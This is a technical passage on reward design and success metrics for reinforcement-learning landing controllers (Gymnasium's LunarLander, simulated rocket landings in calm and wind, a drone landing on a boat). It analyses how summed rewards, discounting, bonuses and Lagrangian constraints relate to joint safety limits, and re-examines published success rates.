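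An infinite penalty does not solve the problem either. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method by Sootla and colleagues that makes the reward minus infinity once a constraint fails, with the aim of finding a policy that satisfies the constraint with probability 1. If gusts make every policy fail occasionally, every policy has an average return of minus infinity, so the returns cannot be used to rank them. The 2026 paper uses a bounded reward instead.

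### LunarLander and its 200-point mark

LunarLander is a small two-dimensional landing simulation in Gymnasium, a software library that is a maintained fork of OpenAI's Gym (Gymnasium home page, *An API standard for reinforcement learning*). An episode counts as a solution if it scores at least 200 points (Gymnasium documentation, *Lunar Lander*).

The exact formula appears in *lunar_lander.py*, the source code of the older Gym version. The current version's change log lists no change to the reward. At each step, the code computes

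Φ = −100√(x² + y²) − 100√(vₓ² + v_y²) − 100|θ| + 10(c₁ + c₂),

where x and y give the position relative to the pad, vₓ and v_y the velocity, and θ the tilt in radians. Each c is 1 if that leg touches the ground and 0 otherwise. The reward for the step is the change in Φ, minus 0.3 points if the main engine fires and 0.03 if a side engine fires. On the final step, the code replaces this reward with +100 if the lander has come to rest, or −100 if its body has hit the ground or it has flown out of view.

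When the simulator adds up these rewards without discounting, the intermediate values of Φ cancel, including the penalty for touchdown speed. A lander that loses 30 points in Φ for its speed at touchdown gets them back when the ground stops it. The penalty for tilt at first contact also cancels if the lander then settles upright, and angular rate never enters Φ. A hard landing therefore scores as well as a soft one as long as the legs keep the body off the ground, and may score slightly better if it needs fewer engine firings.

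The reward also does little to enforce the position limit. The flags that mark the pad stand at x = ±0.2, but the lander receives the final 100 points wherever it comes to rest. Another edition of the Gymnasium documentation describes these 100 points as a reward for "landing safely". The table compares a lander that stops upright at the pad centre with one that stops on a level patch outside the flags. It uses the starting height of about 1.41 and a fuel penalty of 30 points, the figure given for the built-in controller in a code comment.

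| | At the pad centre | At x = 0.3, off the pad |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the starting distance | +141 | +141 |
| Remaining distance | 0 | −30 |
| Two legs on the ground | +20 | +20 |
| Fuel | −30 | −30 |
| Final step | +100 | +100 |
| **Score** | **231** | **201** |

The lander also starts with a random push and earns points for losing that speed, which can only raise both scores. So a score above 200 does not guarantee that the lander touched down on the pad or within a speed limit. A good landing can also score below 200. If the lander starts with almost no speed and fires its main engine for an extra 110 frames, or 2.2 seconds, it scores 198 for landing at the pad centre.

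An average return above 200 is even weaker evidence that a policy stays within the limits. Ninety flights that score 240 and ten crashes that score −100 have an average of 206. To measure a joint success rate, an evaluator has to record the state at first contact and test it against stated limits. This requires some care with units, because the documentation gives a conversion factor of 5 for horizontal velocity and 7.5 for vertical velocity.

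MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander* returns four reward values instead of one: the landing result, the shaping reward, and separate fuel penalties for the main and side engines. This separates safety from fuel use, but the shaping reward still combines position, speed and tilt.

### A reward that pays only for safe landings

These examples show that many scalar rewards represent a joint criterion badly, but not that every scalar reward must. The reward hypothesis, a common assumption in reinforcement learning, is that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal.

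For a joint criterion, such a reward is easy to write. Give 1 point at touchdown if every limit holds, give 0 otherwise, and give nothing during the flight. Without discounting, the return of a flight is 1 if it ends in the safe event S and 0 if it does not, so

J(π) = E[return] = 1 × P(S) + 0 × (1 − P(S)) = P(S).

The average return equals the joint success rate. D is always zero, so the safer policy ranks first, however small its lead. The touchdown state contains everything needed to check the limits, so the reward is also Markov, meaning it depends only on the current state and action (and perhaps the next state).

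The same approach can cover requirements on the whole flight if the state includes a record of what has happened. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the accumulated cost of each constraint to the state and penalises every flight that exceeds a limit. With infinite penalties, the problem has the same optimal policies as one that forbids violations.

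A single reward can sometimes handle a second objective. Zeitler, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints*, cite a theorem for requirements of the form "never enter an unsafe state". If some policy can meet the requirement with certainty, the reward can be modified so that the best policy under it meets the requirement and earns as much of the original reward as any other policy that meets it.

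Ni and colleagues prove a related result for systems without noise. Their reward gives α points for meeting the terminal requirement, deducts more than α for breaking a constraint on the way, and deducts points for each unit of control cost. If the control cost of a successful flight never exceeds τ, the deduction per unit must be less than α/τ. For example, if success earns 100 points and a successful flight uses at most 200 units of fuel, the deduction must be less than half a point per unit. No fuel saving can then compensate for a failed landing, and the best policy under the reward also solves the constrained problem.

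### The costs of the all-limits reward

Expected return equals the success rate only without discounting. With γ = 0.995, a safe landing is worth 0.135 at the start of the flight if it comes after 400 decisions and 0.049 if it comes after 600. A policy that lands in 400 decisions and succeeds 40 percent of the time therefore has an expected return of 0.054, which is higher than the 0.049 earned by a policy that takes 600 decisions and always succeeds.

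The feedback is also sparse at both ends of training, because an untrained policy rarely earns the point and a good one almost always does. At a joint success rate of 99.9 percent, a batch of 120 flights contains no failure 89 percent of the time, and every flight in such a batch earns the same reward. Shaping rewards that leave the ranking unchanged can help at the start, as can other training methods.

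The reward is also the same for every safe landing, regardless of its margins or fuel use. If the designer adds a fuel penalty, D is no longer zero and the ranking condition applies again. Ni and colleagues' guarantee avoids this because, without noise, a policy either succeeds or fails from a given starting state, so Δp can only be 0 or 1. In wind, Δp might be 0.001, and a fuel penalty that was safe without noise may be too large. Their guarantee also requires a weight of zero on any guidance reward, which they acknowledge makes the feedback too sparse to be practical without a further training method.

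The theorem that Zeitler and colleagues cite is similarly restricted because it requires certainty. They also show that when a policy must eventually reach a goal, there may be no best policy. For example, a lander that earns points for hovering but must eventually land can always earn a little more by waiting another step. A time limit removes that problem, but no policy can guarantee a safe landing in every possible gust.

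### Least fuel at 99.9 percent safety

A real specification might ask for the least fuel subject to a joint success rate of at least 99.9 percent. Suppose training could produce three policies:

| Policy | Joint success rate | Average fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Frugal | 99.80% | 70 |
| Middle | 99.90% | 80 |
| Cautious | 99.99% | 82 |

Middle is the right choice because Frugal is not safe enough and Cautious uses more fuel. A reward that gives G points for a safe landing and subtracts 1 point per unit of fuel cannot select Middle, whatever the value of G. Middle ranks above Frugal only if G exceeds 10 / 0.001 = 10,000, and above Cautious only if G is less than 2 / 0.0009, or about 2,200. Frugal scores highest when G is below about 6,300, and Cautious scores highest when G is above that.

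If the operator may choose a policy at random before each flight, flying Cautious 53 percent of the time and Frugal otherwise is even better, giving 99.9 percent safety for an average of 76.3 units of fuel. But this mixture is optimal at only one value of G, where Frugal alone earns exactly as much, so training may produce a policy that fails the requirement.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues found the same obstacle in a simple patrol task (*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a place between them. It can do this by choosing at random between its two available moves at every step, but no fixed weighting of the three rewards ensures that training finds such a policy. If one region has a higher reward than the other, the best policy neglects the region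 with the lower reward, and if all three rewards are equal, every policy earns the same return.

One solution makes the weights part of the state and adjusts them during operation, raising the weight of any requirement that is falling behind. In the patrol task, the agent can make up a shortfall while it is still operating. A landing success rate is measured over many flights, so a similar scheme for landing would have to carry information from one flight to the next.

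### Which rankings a single reward can express

Skalse and Abate give a general form of this result for objectives that rank policies by the average returns of several separate rewards. A single Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking only if some weighted sum of the separate rewards does. Apart from degenerate cases, their examples of objectives that fail this test include maximising one average return subject to a threshold on another, which is the fuel problem above, and ranking policies by the worst of several averages.

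If policies can be mixed at random, no finite G can enforce a strict order of priority, in which safety comes first and fuel only breaks ties. The ranking condition requires G to exceed D/Δp for every pair of policies, but mixtures can have success rates arbitrarily close together, so D/Δp has no upper limit. With a fixed, finite list of policies, there is a smallest non-zero Δp, so a large enough G exists.

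The joint success rate is the average of the all-limits reward, so the theorem does not apply to it. The problem arises when a designer wants to combine that rate with another objective in a way that a weighted sum cannot match.

If a reward only has to make the desired policy optimal, the problem is easy in principle. Skalse and Abate note that for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. They still require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training on a complex task seldom finds the best one. A reward with the right optimum can rank an unsafe policy above a safe one, and training may stop at the unsafe policy. Writing a reward for a particular policy also requires the designer to know already which policy is best.

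Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study a weaker demand, where the designer only separates acceptable policies from unacceptable ones. One of their examples has two states with two actions in each. Every policy is acceptable except the one that takes the second action in both states. In landing terms, a fast descent and late braking might each be safe alone but unsafe together. Any Markov reward that makes all three acceptable policies optimal also makes the unacceptable one optimal.

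A reward that subtracts a point for each use of the second action ranks the unacceptable policy last. But it also penalises a fast descent alone or late braking alone, both of which the criterion allows. For finite environments, Abel and colleagues provide algorithms that construct a suitable reward or show that none exists.

The difficulty in the example arises because the state does not record the earlier choice. A lander's speed and height when it starts to brake, by contrast, reflect how fast it descended, and its touchdown speed reflects both that descent and the braking. A reward based on whether the limits are met at touchdown can therefore penalise the dangerous combination without penalising either choice on its own.

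## A worked case: the reward and results of a simulated rocket landing

In October 2026, Chowdhury and Joshi released two preprints about learned landings of a simulated rocket. Their far-range study has no wind and reports success in 99.98 percent of 100,000 flights. Their wind study adds weather and reports a success rate of 96.656 percent. Both give the reward formula and detailed touchdown results, so a reader can calculate the reward for a failed landing and check what each success rate covers.

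### The simulator and the training stages

The rocket starts 1,000 to 1,500 units from the pad and about 1,100 units up, already descending and tilted by 15 degrees on average. If the simulator's gravity represents Earth's, these distances are roughly 390 to 580 metres from the pad and 430 metres up. The engine is either on or off, and its thrust is nearly three times the pull of gravity. In the far-range study, an average flight lasts 49 seconds, or 985 decisions.

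Chowdhury and Joshi train the policy with PPO in three stages. The policy first learns to fly to a hover point above the pad (4 million decisions), then to descend softly from a starting point near the pad (2.5 million), and finally to do both in one flight (8 million).

PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return from each state. The reward changes after the hover stage, which makes the old critic's predictions useless, so Chowdhury and Joshi start a new critic and train it alone for 100,000 decisions before updating the policy again. To keep the policy from losing earlier skills, they mix in flights from earlier stages, which make up 15 percent of the second stage and 20 percent of the third. They did not train a comparison policy without the stages, so the results do not show how much this schedule helped.

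### What the reward pays for

In the final stage, the rocket earns 0.08 points for each unit it moves closer to the pad. In Chowdhury and Joshi's example, a flight that starts 1,131 units away and ends 7 units from the centre earns about 90 points this way.

Smaller reward terms apply at every decision. The rocket loses points for rotating fast, using the engine, moving too fast horizontally and descending faster than a braking profile allows. That profile uses 60 percent of the available braking and has a target touchdown speed of 0.07 units per frame, about half the limit of 0.15. Each decision also carries a time penalty of 0.015 points. The rocket earns a bonus for thrust in a useful direction.

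A successful landing then earns

40 + 10η + 5(1 − θ/10°),

where θ is the tilt and η measures softness, falling from 1 at zero vertical speed to 0 at the speed limit. An average landing in the far-range study touches down at 0.106 units per frame with a tilt of 0.4 degrees, so it earns 47.8 points.

A crash costs 15 points plus a penalty for each excess, up to a cap:

| Excess at touchdown | Largest extra penalty | Reached at |
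|---|---|---|
| Vertical speed above 0.15 units per frame | 15 | 2.15 units per frame |
| Tilt above 10° | 5 | 55° |
| Distance beyond 16 units | 8 | 116 units |
| Horizontal speed above 0.25 units per frame | 8 | 1.25 units per frame |

Chowdhury and Joshi multiply all these rewards by 0.1 before training. The figures below are unscaled unless stated otherwise.

### A landing just over the speed limit

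Suppose two upright rockets fly almost identical approaches. One touches down at 0.15 units per frame, exactly on the limit, and the other at 0.16.

| | Touchdown at 0.15 | Touchdown at 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress towards the pad | +90 | +90 |
| Time, over 985 decisions | −15 | −15 |
| Terminal reward | +45 | −15 |
| **Sum** | **120** | **60** |
| **Sum after scaling** | **12** | **6** |

The excess of 0.01 adds less than 0.1 points to the basic crash penalty of 15. (The far-range study's formula, as printed, adds the limit to the descent speed instead of subtracting it. That would make the total penalty 17.3 points, but the wind study's version has the expected sign.)

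The table leaves out terms that depend on the flight path. Chowdhury and Joshi put the total return of a successful flight at around 10 after scaling. A flight that fails by 0.01 units per frame gets 6 less, so it still returns about 4.

They nevertheless describe the returns of failed flights as strongly negative. This is true of a rocket that covers only 200 units and then falls hard to the ground, because it earns 16 points for progress and loses at least 38 for the crash. But a rocket that reaches the pad area has already earned more than the largest possible crash penalty, which is 51 points with every excess at its cap.

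The safe landing still scores 60 points more than the near miss, so one percentage point of success is worth 0.6 points, the same as the time penalty for 40 decisions. Without discounting, landing two seconds sooner would therefore roughly offset one more failure in every 100 flights.

Positive returns for failed landings also make training curves hard to interpret. In the wind study's final training stage, the average scaled return stays around 9 to 10 for much of the run. If every success returned 10 and every failure 4, an average of 9.4 would mean one flight in ten failed. Chowdhury and Joshi caution that the reward curve cannot establish the success rate, which they measure in separate test flights.

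### The landing bonus at different points in the flight

The table applies the study's discount factor of 0.995 to a 45-point landing bonus.

| Time to touchdown | Decisions left | Value of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 49 seconds | 985 | 0.3 |
| 30 seconds | 600 | 2.2 |
| 10 seconds | 200 | 16.5 |
| 1 second | 20 | 40.7 |
| At touchdown | 0 | 45 |

At the start of an average flight, the whole bonus is worth as much as moving four units closer to the pad, so it hardly affects the choice of route.

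Chowdhury and Joshi argue that this matters less than it might seem, because progress is rewarded immediately and the landing bonus arrives soon after the commands that control touchdown. They also note that the critic predicts returns almost perfectly, but those returns are discounted, so its accuracy doesn't give the landing any more weight at the start.

They do not claim that 0.995 is the best discount factor, and they suggest testing 0.99 and 0.999 as well. Over 985 decisions, a factor of 0.99 would reduce the 45-point bonus to 0.002 points, while 0.999 would leave it at about 17.

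### Results without wind, limit by limit

The far-range study reports how many of its 100,000 test flights met each limit:

| Limit | Flights that met it | Average, as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt | 100,000 | 4% |
| Vertical speed | 100,000 | 70% |
| Horizontal speed | 100,000 | 5% |
| Distance from pad centre | 99,980 | 44% |
| **All four** | **99,980** | |

All 20 failures missed the pad, so the joint success rate equals the marginal rate for position.

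No flight exceeded the vertical speed limit, although the averages would suggest this was the most likely failure. Vertical speed comes closest to its limit on average, and the limit is only 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. If the speeds were normally distributed, about 80 flights in 100,000 would exceed it. The position limit is 4.5 standard deviations above the mean, which would correspond to fewer than one failure in 100,000, but 20 flights exceeded it. The mean and standard deviation evidently do not predict how often flights exceed the limits.

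The rocket also tends to land off-centre. Its average final coordinates are 3.7 and 5.6 units from the centre, with a spread of about 2 units in each. If these are signed coordinates, the policy consistently lands to one side of the pad. The reward does little to discourage this, because the success bonus does not depend on position and the penalty for distance near the ground is small.

Chowdhury and Joshi checked the tilt limit after the flights using the recorded touchdown states. The simulator's success flag did not require an upright landing. They acknowledge that the simulator has no disturbances, so the result describes performance in that simulation, not the reliability of a real rocket.

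### The baseline's success rate of 68.31 percent

For comparison, Chowdhury and Joshi report that their earlier policy succeeded in 68.31 percent of 100,000 flights. When they published that policy with two colleagues in 2024, they reported success in 84 percent of 100 flights. Chance is unlikely to explain a drop of nearly 16 percentage points, so the test conditions or the definition of success probably changed.

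The baseline's touchdown speeds make the definition doubtful. Its vertical speed is 0.190 ± 0.045 units per frame, so the average landing is too fast for the limit of 0.15. Cantelli's inequality gives the largest share of flights that could still meet the limit. For any distribution with standard deviation σ, the share of values at least k below the mean is no more than

σ² / (σ² + k²).

Here σ is 0.045 and k is 0.190 − 0.150 = 0.040, which gives 0.002025 / 0.003625, or 56 percent. If the speeds describe all the flights, at most 56 percent of them met the vertical limit, so at most 56 percent met all four limits.

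A success rate of 68.31 percent is therefore impossible under those four limits. The conflict is worse if the speeds describe only the successful flights, because none of those flights could exceed 0.15. The figures could agree if the speeds came only from failed flights, but the comparison presents the speeds as results for the whole test set. More likely, the baseline's success rate is based on a different test. Chowdhury and Joshi call the baseline's original success criterion coarse.

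The baseline's starting positions are also unclear. The far-range study states that the baseline started almost directly above the pad, but also attributes its failures partly to being unable to cross the long distance from the wider starting range. The improvement from 68.31 to 99.98 percent may therefore reflect differences in the test as well as a better policy.

### The rocket in wind

The wind study adds wind, gusts, noisy sensors, air drag, delayed commands, and errors in thrust and steering. A severity setting from 0 to 1 controls their strength. At full severity, the average wind at a reference height is 0.6 to 1.5 units per frame, or about 14 to 35 metres per second if the simulated gravity equals Earth's.

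Chowdhury and Joshi raise the maximum severity gradually during the first half of each training stage. They also extend the soft-descent stage to 4 million decisions. In the final test, the success rate stays close to 99 percent up to a severity of 0.6 and then falls:

| Severity | Flights | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (calm) | 15,218 | 98.84% |
| Above 0, up to 0.2 | 17,059 | 98.82% |
| Above 0.2, up to 0.4 | 16,936 | 99.08% |
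| Above 0.4, up to 0.6 | 16,825 | 99.01% |
| Above 0.6, up to 0.8 | 17,097 | 96.32% |
| Above 0.8, up to 1 | 16,865 | 88.07% |
| **All flights** | **100,000** | **96.656%** |

On average, 96.656 percent of flights succeed, but in the strongest winds, 1.2 to 1.5 units per frame, only 68.10 percent do. Strong wind usually comes with more turbulence and sensor noise in this simulator, so wind alone may not account for the whole decline. An operator who expected only severe conditions would need the success rate for those conditions rather than the average.

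The two studies define success differently, so the fall from 99.98 to 96.656 percent does not measure the effect of bad weather. The wind study leaves out tilt and raises the vertical-speed limit from 0.15 to 0.2 units per frame. A rocket landing at the new limit has 78 percent more vertical kinetic energy than one landing at the old limit.

Even in calm conditions and with the looser test, the wind policy fails in 1.16 percent of flights, 58 times the failure rate in the far-range study. Drag still acts on the rocket in those flights, and the policy also had to learn to handle storms. It also flies faster, with successful flights averaging 26 seconds instead of 49. The studies do not separate the effects of these differences.

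### Touchdown tilt without a tilt limit

Among the wind study's successful landings, the average tilt is 4.9 degrees and the largest is 50.71 degrees. Chowdhury and Joshi warn that a landing with a tilt of 50.71 degrees raises serious concerns about stability. They do not give the success rate with a 10-degree tilt limit added, because separate summaries of tilt are not enough to calculate it exactly.

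The summaries still put bounds on the joint rate with the tilt limit. The 95th percentile of tilt among successful landings is 10.149 degrees, so at least 5 percent of these landings exceed 10 degrees, and the joint rate is at most 0.95 × 96.656, or 91.8 percent. With a standard deviation of 2.8 degrees, Cantelli's inequality applied above the mean shows that at most 23.5 percent of successful landings exceed 10 degrees, so the joint rate is at least about 74 percent. The true rate is probably near the upper bound, since 10 degrees is only slightly below the 95th percentile.

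Restoring the vertical limit of 0.15 could lower the rate further. The 95th percentile of vertical speed is 0.147, so at most 5 percent of the landings now counted as successful would fail under the stricter limit. Under the far-range study's four limits, the wind policy's joint rate is therefore between about 69 and 91.8 percent.

The reward helps explain the tilted landings. In the final training stage, Chowdhury and Joshi remove the in-flight tilt penalties so the rocket can lean to steer and brake. The landing bonus still falls by half a point per degree, but a rocket tilted by 50.71 degrees receives at least 19.6 points if it meets the other limits. A rocket lying flat at 90 degrees would receive at least zero points, which is at least 15 more than an upright rocket that narrowly misses the pad.

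The far-range study uses the same bonus, also without tilt penalties during the final stage, yet its landings are almost upright. This is probably because, without wind, the rocket doesn't need to lean much just before touchdown. When the reward doesn't enforce a limit, a policy can still meet that limit in some conditions and break it in others.

### How the landings in wind failed

The wind study recorded 3,237 failed touchdowns and 107 flights that ran out of time. The marginal rates can be calculated from its counts of each combination of failures. The table treats a flight that never landed as failing every limit.

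| Limit | Flights that met it | Marginal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from pad centre | 96,714 | 96.71% |
| Vertical speed | 99,402 | 99.40% |
| Horizontal speed | 99,441 | 99.44% |
| **All three** | **96,656** | **96.66%** |

Of the failed touchdowns, 2,677 missed the pad but met both speed limits, and 366 broke all three limits. In total, 383 touchdowns broke both the vertical and horizontal speed limits, compared with about two expected if these faults were independent. Because the faults overlapped this much, the share of touchdowns that met all three limits is close to the share that landed on the pad.

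Severe weather is a likely shared cause of the failures. The highest severity band contains 1,907 of the failed touchdowns and 105 of the 107 timeouts. None of the 263 flights that ran out of fuel succeeded, although the average successful flight used only 169 of its 1,000 units of fuel. Chowdhury and Joshi identify sideways braking and position control near the ground as the main targets for improvement.

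### A short reporting procedure

A report on a landing policy can avoid most of these ambiguities by giving four things:

1. **The limits.** List every limit with its units and the moment of measurement. State whether the same limits define success in training, in testing and for any baseline.
2. **Each marginal rate.** Give the share of flights that met each limit, and state how the count treats flights that never landed.
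3. **The joint rate.** Count the flights that met every limit, overall and in the hardest conditions. Include the combinations of limits that failed together.
4. **The worst margins.** Compute M, the smallest normalised margin, for every touchdown. Report its minimum and a low percentile, and name the limit responsible.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2024) come close to this format in *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning*. They test a policy on a detailed rocket model from LandSpace, a Chinese launch company, and list limits on position, velocity, attitude and angular rates. Across a million flights, the joint success rate is 97.39 percent. Another 0.47 percent of flights never land, mostly because the rocket stops descending too early and starts to climb.

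For each limit, Jiang and colleagues also give a marginal rate, which is the share of landings that meet that limit, and a 99th-percentile error. Vertical speed has the lowest rate, at 98.31 percent, and its 99th-percentile error is 1.09 metres per second against a limit of 1. The vertical speed limit is therefore the hardest to meet, but these figures do not give the worst margin of each flight. In the wind study, the most tilted "successful" landing would have a margin of −4.1 under a 10-degree limit.

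## Training a policy towards all the limits at once

A designer who wants a policy to meet every limit has several alternatives to a plain weighted sum of errors. The smallest change is to add a bonus for a fully successful landing, and the largest is to stop summing rewards. Trajectory optimisation, the established alternative to learning, imposes the touchdown conditions on a mathematical model of the vehicle.

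### A bonus for meeting every limit

The simplest method keeps the summed reward and adds κ points at touchdown if all the limits hold:

return = Σ γᵗrₜ + γᵀκ·1[M ≥ 0].

The last factor equals 1 if the worst normalised margin M is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. If this bonus is the only reward and there is no discounting, the average return is proportional to the joint success rate. Other rewards, if added, can outweigh the bonus.

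Gaudet and colleagues set κ to 10 for their Mars lander. They also limited its pitch and roll to about 80 degrees during the descent. If the lander tilts further, it loses 100 points and the flight ends. Most of the other rewards are negative, so a policy could gain by tipping over early to avoid later penalties. To prevent this, they added a small positive reward at every step.

In 2018 they wrote that a large penalty and an early end to the flight were enough to prevent violations of the attitude limit during the descent once learning had converged. A lander that breaks a touchdown limit only forfeits the 10-point bonus, and the 5.2-metre miss in their tests shows that the policy sometimes broke one. They also stopped training while performance was still improving, so their tests do not show what a converged policy would do.

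Later work gives conditions for how large a penalty must be. Ni and colleagues describe a method by Zhang and colleagues that leaves the best policy unchanged if the penalty exceeds a certain threshold, but that method does not specify a usable range. Their own conditions do, for systems without noise. Suppose a landing should take as little time as possible, with a bonus B for meeting the touchdown requirement and a penalty P for breaking a constraint on the way. They require

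P > B·γ^(t_c − t_max),

where t_c is the shortest possible landing time if the in-flight constraints do not apply, and t_max is the time limit. The condition ensures that even the latest possible penalty outweighs the earliest possible bonus when both are discounted to the start of the flight. With γ = 0.99, a fastest landing of 400 decisions and a limit of 600, the penalty must be at least 7.5 times the bonus.

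Ni and colleagues also limit the weight of any guidance reward, such as credit for approaching the pad. With the same numbers and a guidance signal between −1 and 1, their formula allows a weight of about one eight-millionth of the bonus, which is too little to help a policy find the pad. So they solve easier problems first and use each policy to help train the next. They train a policy without the in-flight constraints, use it to measure t_c, and then add the constraints and finally the fuel cost.

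Jiang and colleagues use an existing controller to address the same shortage of feedback. Their rocket starts about 2,000 metres up, falling at roughly 300 metres per second, in winds that the policy cannot observe. They state that standard PPO and SAC fail if the only reward is 1 point for meeting all the terminal limits. A conventional controller for the same rocket succeeds in only 8 percent of flights, but that is much better than random commands.

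In training, that controller flies the first part of each descent and the learned policy takes over for the rest. Jiang and colleagues draw the handover time at random between zero and an upper bound. Early in training, some handovers happen close to the ground, where the policy has a fair chance of earning the point. Whenever the success rate passes a threshold, they lower the bound, until the policy flies the whole descent. Moving a fixed handover time in large steps would suddenly put the policy in unfamiliar states, which could make it lose what it had already learned.

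With this method, the success rate rose to 97 percent. Jiang and colleagues also refined the reward and the conditions for ending a flight, so the handover method may not account for all the improvement.

### Multiplied terms and the worst margin

A bonus given only when a landing meets every limit does not distinguish a landing that barely fails from one that fails badly. Multiplying several scores gives graded feedback, and one very bad score still brings the product close to zero.

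Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Informed Landing Window Planning for UAV Landing on USV*, use such a product to land a simulated drone on an uncrewed boat in rough seas:

touchdown term = 1000·exp(−v²/0.405)·exp(−θ²/0.01).

Here θ is the tilt of the deck and v is the drone's vertical speed relative to the deck. The printed symbol for v is ambiguous, but vertical speed fits the rest of the reward. The table compares the product with an average of the two scores, assuming v is in metres per second and θ is in radians.

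| Vertical speed | Deck tilt | Multiplied | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | 1° | 879 | 938 |
| 0.2 m/s | 10° | 43 | 477 |
| 1.0 m/s | 1° | 82 | 527 |
| 1.0 m/s | 10° | 4 | 66 |

The product penalises a single bad value much more heavily than the average does, but it still allows trade-offs. If the limits are 0.5 m/s and 8 degrees, a landing at 0.45 m/s on a deck tilted by 7 degrees meets both and scores 136 points. A landing at 0.6 m/s on a level deck breaks the speed limit but scores 411.

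Li and colleagues add this product to four other terms, so the problems of a summed reward remain. As printed, the touchdown term applies at every decision while the drone is vertically within 0.5 metres of the deck and laterally within 0.25 metres of its target. A drone hovering there over a level deck would earn up to 1,000 points per decision. A successful landing earns 5,000 points once, so hovering for six decisions could earn more than landing.

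It is unclear whether the trained policy exploits this, because Li and colleagues publish plots of four motion segments but no success rate. The plots show the drone slowing or climbing before the deck tilts sharply. It can do this because a separate network gives it a one-second forecast of the deck's roll and pitch, though not of its vertical motion.

Another option is to set the reward to the worst margin M at touchdown, so that a good value for one quantity cannot offset a bad one in the same landing. But training averages M over many landings. A policy with M = 0.5 in 90 percent of landings and M = −1 in the rest averages 0.35, so it ranks above a policy that always lands safely with M = 0.1.

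A designer can keep most of the benefit by combining the margin with the all-limits bonus:

terminal reward = 1[M ≥ 0] + c·M, with M clipped to the range −1 to 1.

The average of the second term can differ between two policies by at most 2c. If there are no other rewards or discounting, a policy whose joint success rate is more than 2c higher therefore always ranks first. With c = 0.001, the margin can outweigh a difference in success rate of at most 0.2 percentage points.

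The minimum also responds to only one limit at a time. If tilt is the worst quantity, a small improvement in speed earns nothing. A smooth minimum spreads the feedback:

M_k = −(1/k)·ln Σ exp(−k·mⱼ),

where mⱼ is the margin for limit j. M_k is never larger than M, so a positive M_k still means that every limit holds. For four limits and k = 20, it is at most 0.07 below M.

Temporal-logic rewards apply the same idea to the whole flight. The reward is the robustness of a requirement such as "stay clear of obstacles and eventually land within every limit". Robustness depends on the best and worst moments of the flight, so the policy's state may need to include a record of them.

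Zeitler and colleagues instead turn a temporal-logic requirement into an ordinary reward on a modified problem. A best policy may not exist, but they show that for any chosen margin, some policy meets the requirement with certainty and earns within that margin of the highest attainable reward. Their proof constructs such a policy by switching between two others. For example, a survey drone could hover and collect data for a set number of steps, then switch to a policy that always lands. Until the switch, it must avoid every state from which a landing is no longer certain. Hovering for longer brings the reward closer to the maximum. Like the earlier theorem for unsafe states, this result requires certainty, which wind may rule out.

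### A cap on the failure rate

Constrained reinforcement learning separates the requirement from the objective. For a landing, it can take the form

maximise J(π) subject to P(any limit broken) ≤ δ,

where J covers goals such as saving fuel and δ is the acceptable failure rate. A common way to solve this is to subtract λ points for each failed landing and adjust λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, during training:

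λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured rate − δ)).

The step size η determines how fast λ changes. Suppose δ is 1 percent, η is 500 and λ is 100. If 3 percent of the landings in a batch fail, λ rises by 500 × 0.02 = 10, to 110. If 0.4 percent fail in a later batch, λ falls by 3. The maximum in the formula prevents λ from becoming negative, because a negative λ would reward failed landings.

The designer no longer has to guess how many points a safe landing should be worth, but the final policy may still break the cap, here 0.1 percent. Of two hypothetical policies from the earlier fuel example, Frugal fails in 0.2 percent of landings, while Cautious fails in 0.01 percent but uses 12 more units of fuel. When λ is below about 6,300, training favours Frugal, which breaks the cap, so λ rises. Above that value, training favours Cautious, which is safer than necessary, so λ falls. Training can therefore alternate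 between the two and meet the cap only on average. If it stops on Frugal, the designer has a policy that fails twice as often as the cap allows.

Rare failures also make the measured rate erratic. With a cap of 0.1 percent and batches of 120 landings, the measured rate is zero if no landing fails and 0.83 percent if one does. The multiplier λ therefore falls slightly after most batches and jumps after a few. Larger batches give steadier estimates, but λ then responds more slowly to changes in the policy.

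Constrained methods often cap an average or total cost instead of a probability. Zeitler and colleagues point out that it is hard to find a threshold for such a cost that guarantees the system never enters an unsafe state. In a landing, the cost might be the speed above the limit, averaged over all landings with safe ones counted as zero. Three very different policies all meet a cap of 0.01 m/s:

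| Share of landings above the speed limit | Excess in each of those landings | Average excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 5 m/s | 0.01 m/s |
| 10% | 0.1 m/s | 0.01 m/s |
| 50% | 0.02 m/s | 0.01 m/s |

Markov's inequality gives the strongest conclusion that the average alone supports:

P(excess ≥ a) ≤ average excess / a.

If landings exceed the speed limit by an average of 0.01 m/s, at most 1 percent of them can exceed it by 1 m/s or more. For an excess of 0.01 m/s, the bound is 100 percent, so half or more of all landings could be slightly too fast. Discounting weakens the cap further. If γ is 0.995 and touchdown comes after 600 decisions, a discounted average of 0.01 m/s corresponds to an actual average of 0.2 m/s.

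A cap on the probability of failure has the opposite weakness, because a landing 0.01 m/s over the limit counts the same as one 5 m/s over. A designer who cares about both how often landings fail and how badly can impose a separate constraint on each.

The designer also has to choose between one constraint for the whole event and a separate constraint for each limit. Separate constraints have separate multipliers, so training can put more weight on whichever limit the policy is failing to meet. Splitting δ among the limits guarantees the joint requirement, but can be too strict when the same flight breaks several limits. In Chowdhury and Joshi's wind study, the failure rates for position, vertical speed and horizontal speed add up to 4.4 percent, while only 3.3 percent of flights fail. That policy would meet a joint cap of 3.5 percent, but would break at least one of the separate caps if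 they added up to 3.5 percent.

A single constraint on meeting all the limits at once measures exactly what the specification requires, but its penalty is the same whichever limit failed. A reasonable compromise is to add feedback for each limit during training and judge the policy by how often it meets all of them together.

### Penalising a lost stopping margin

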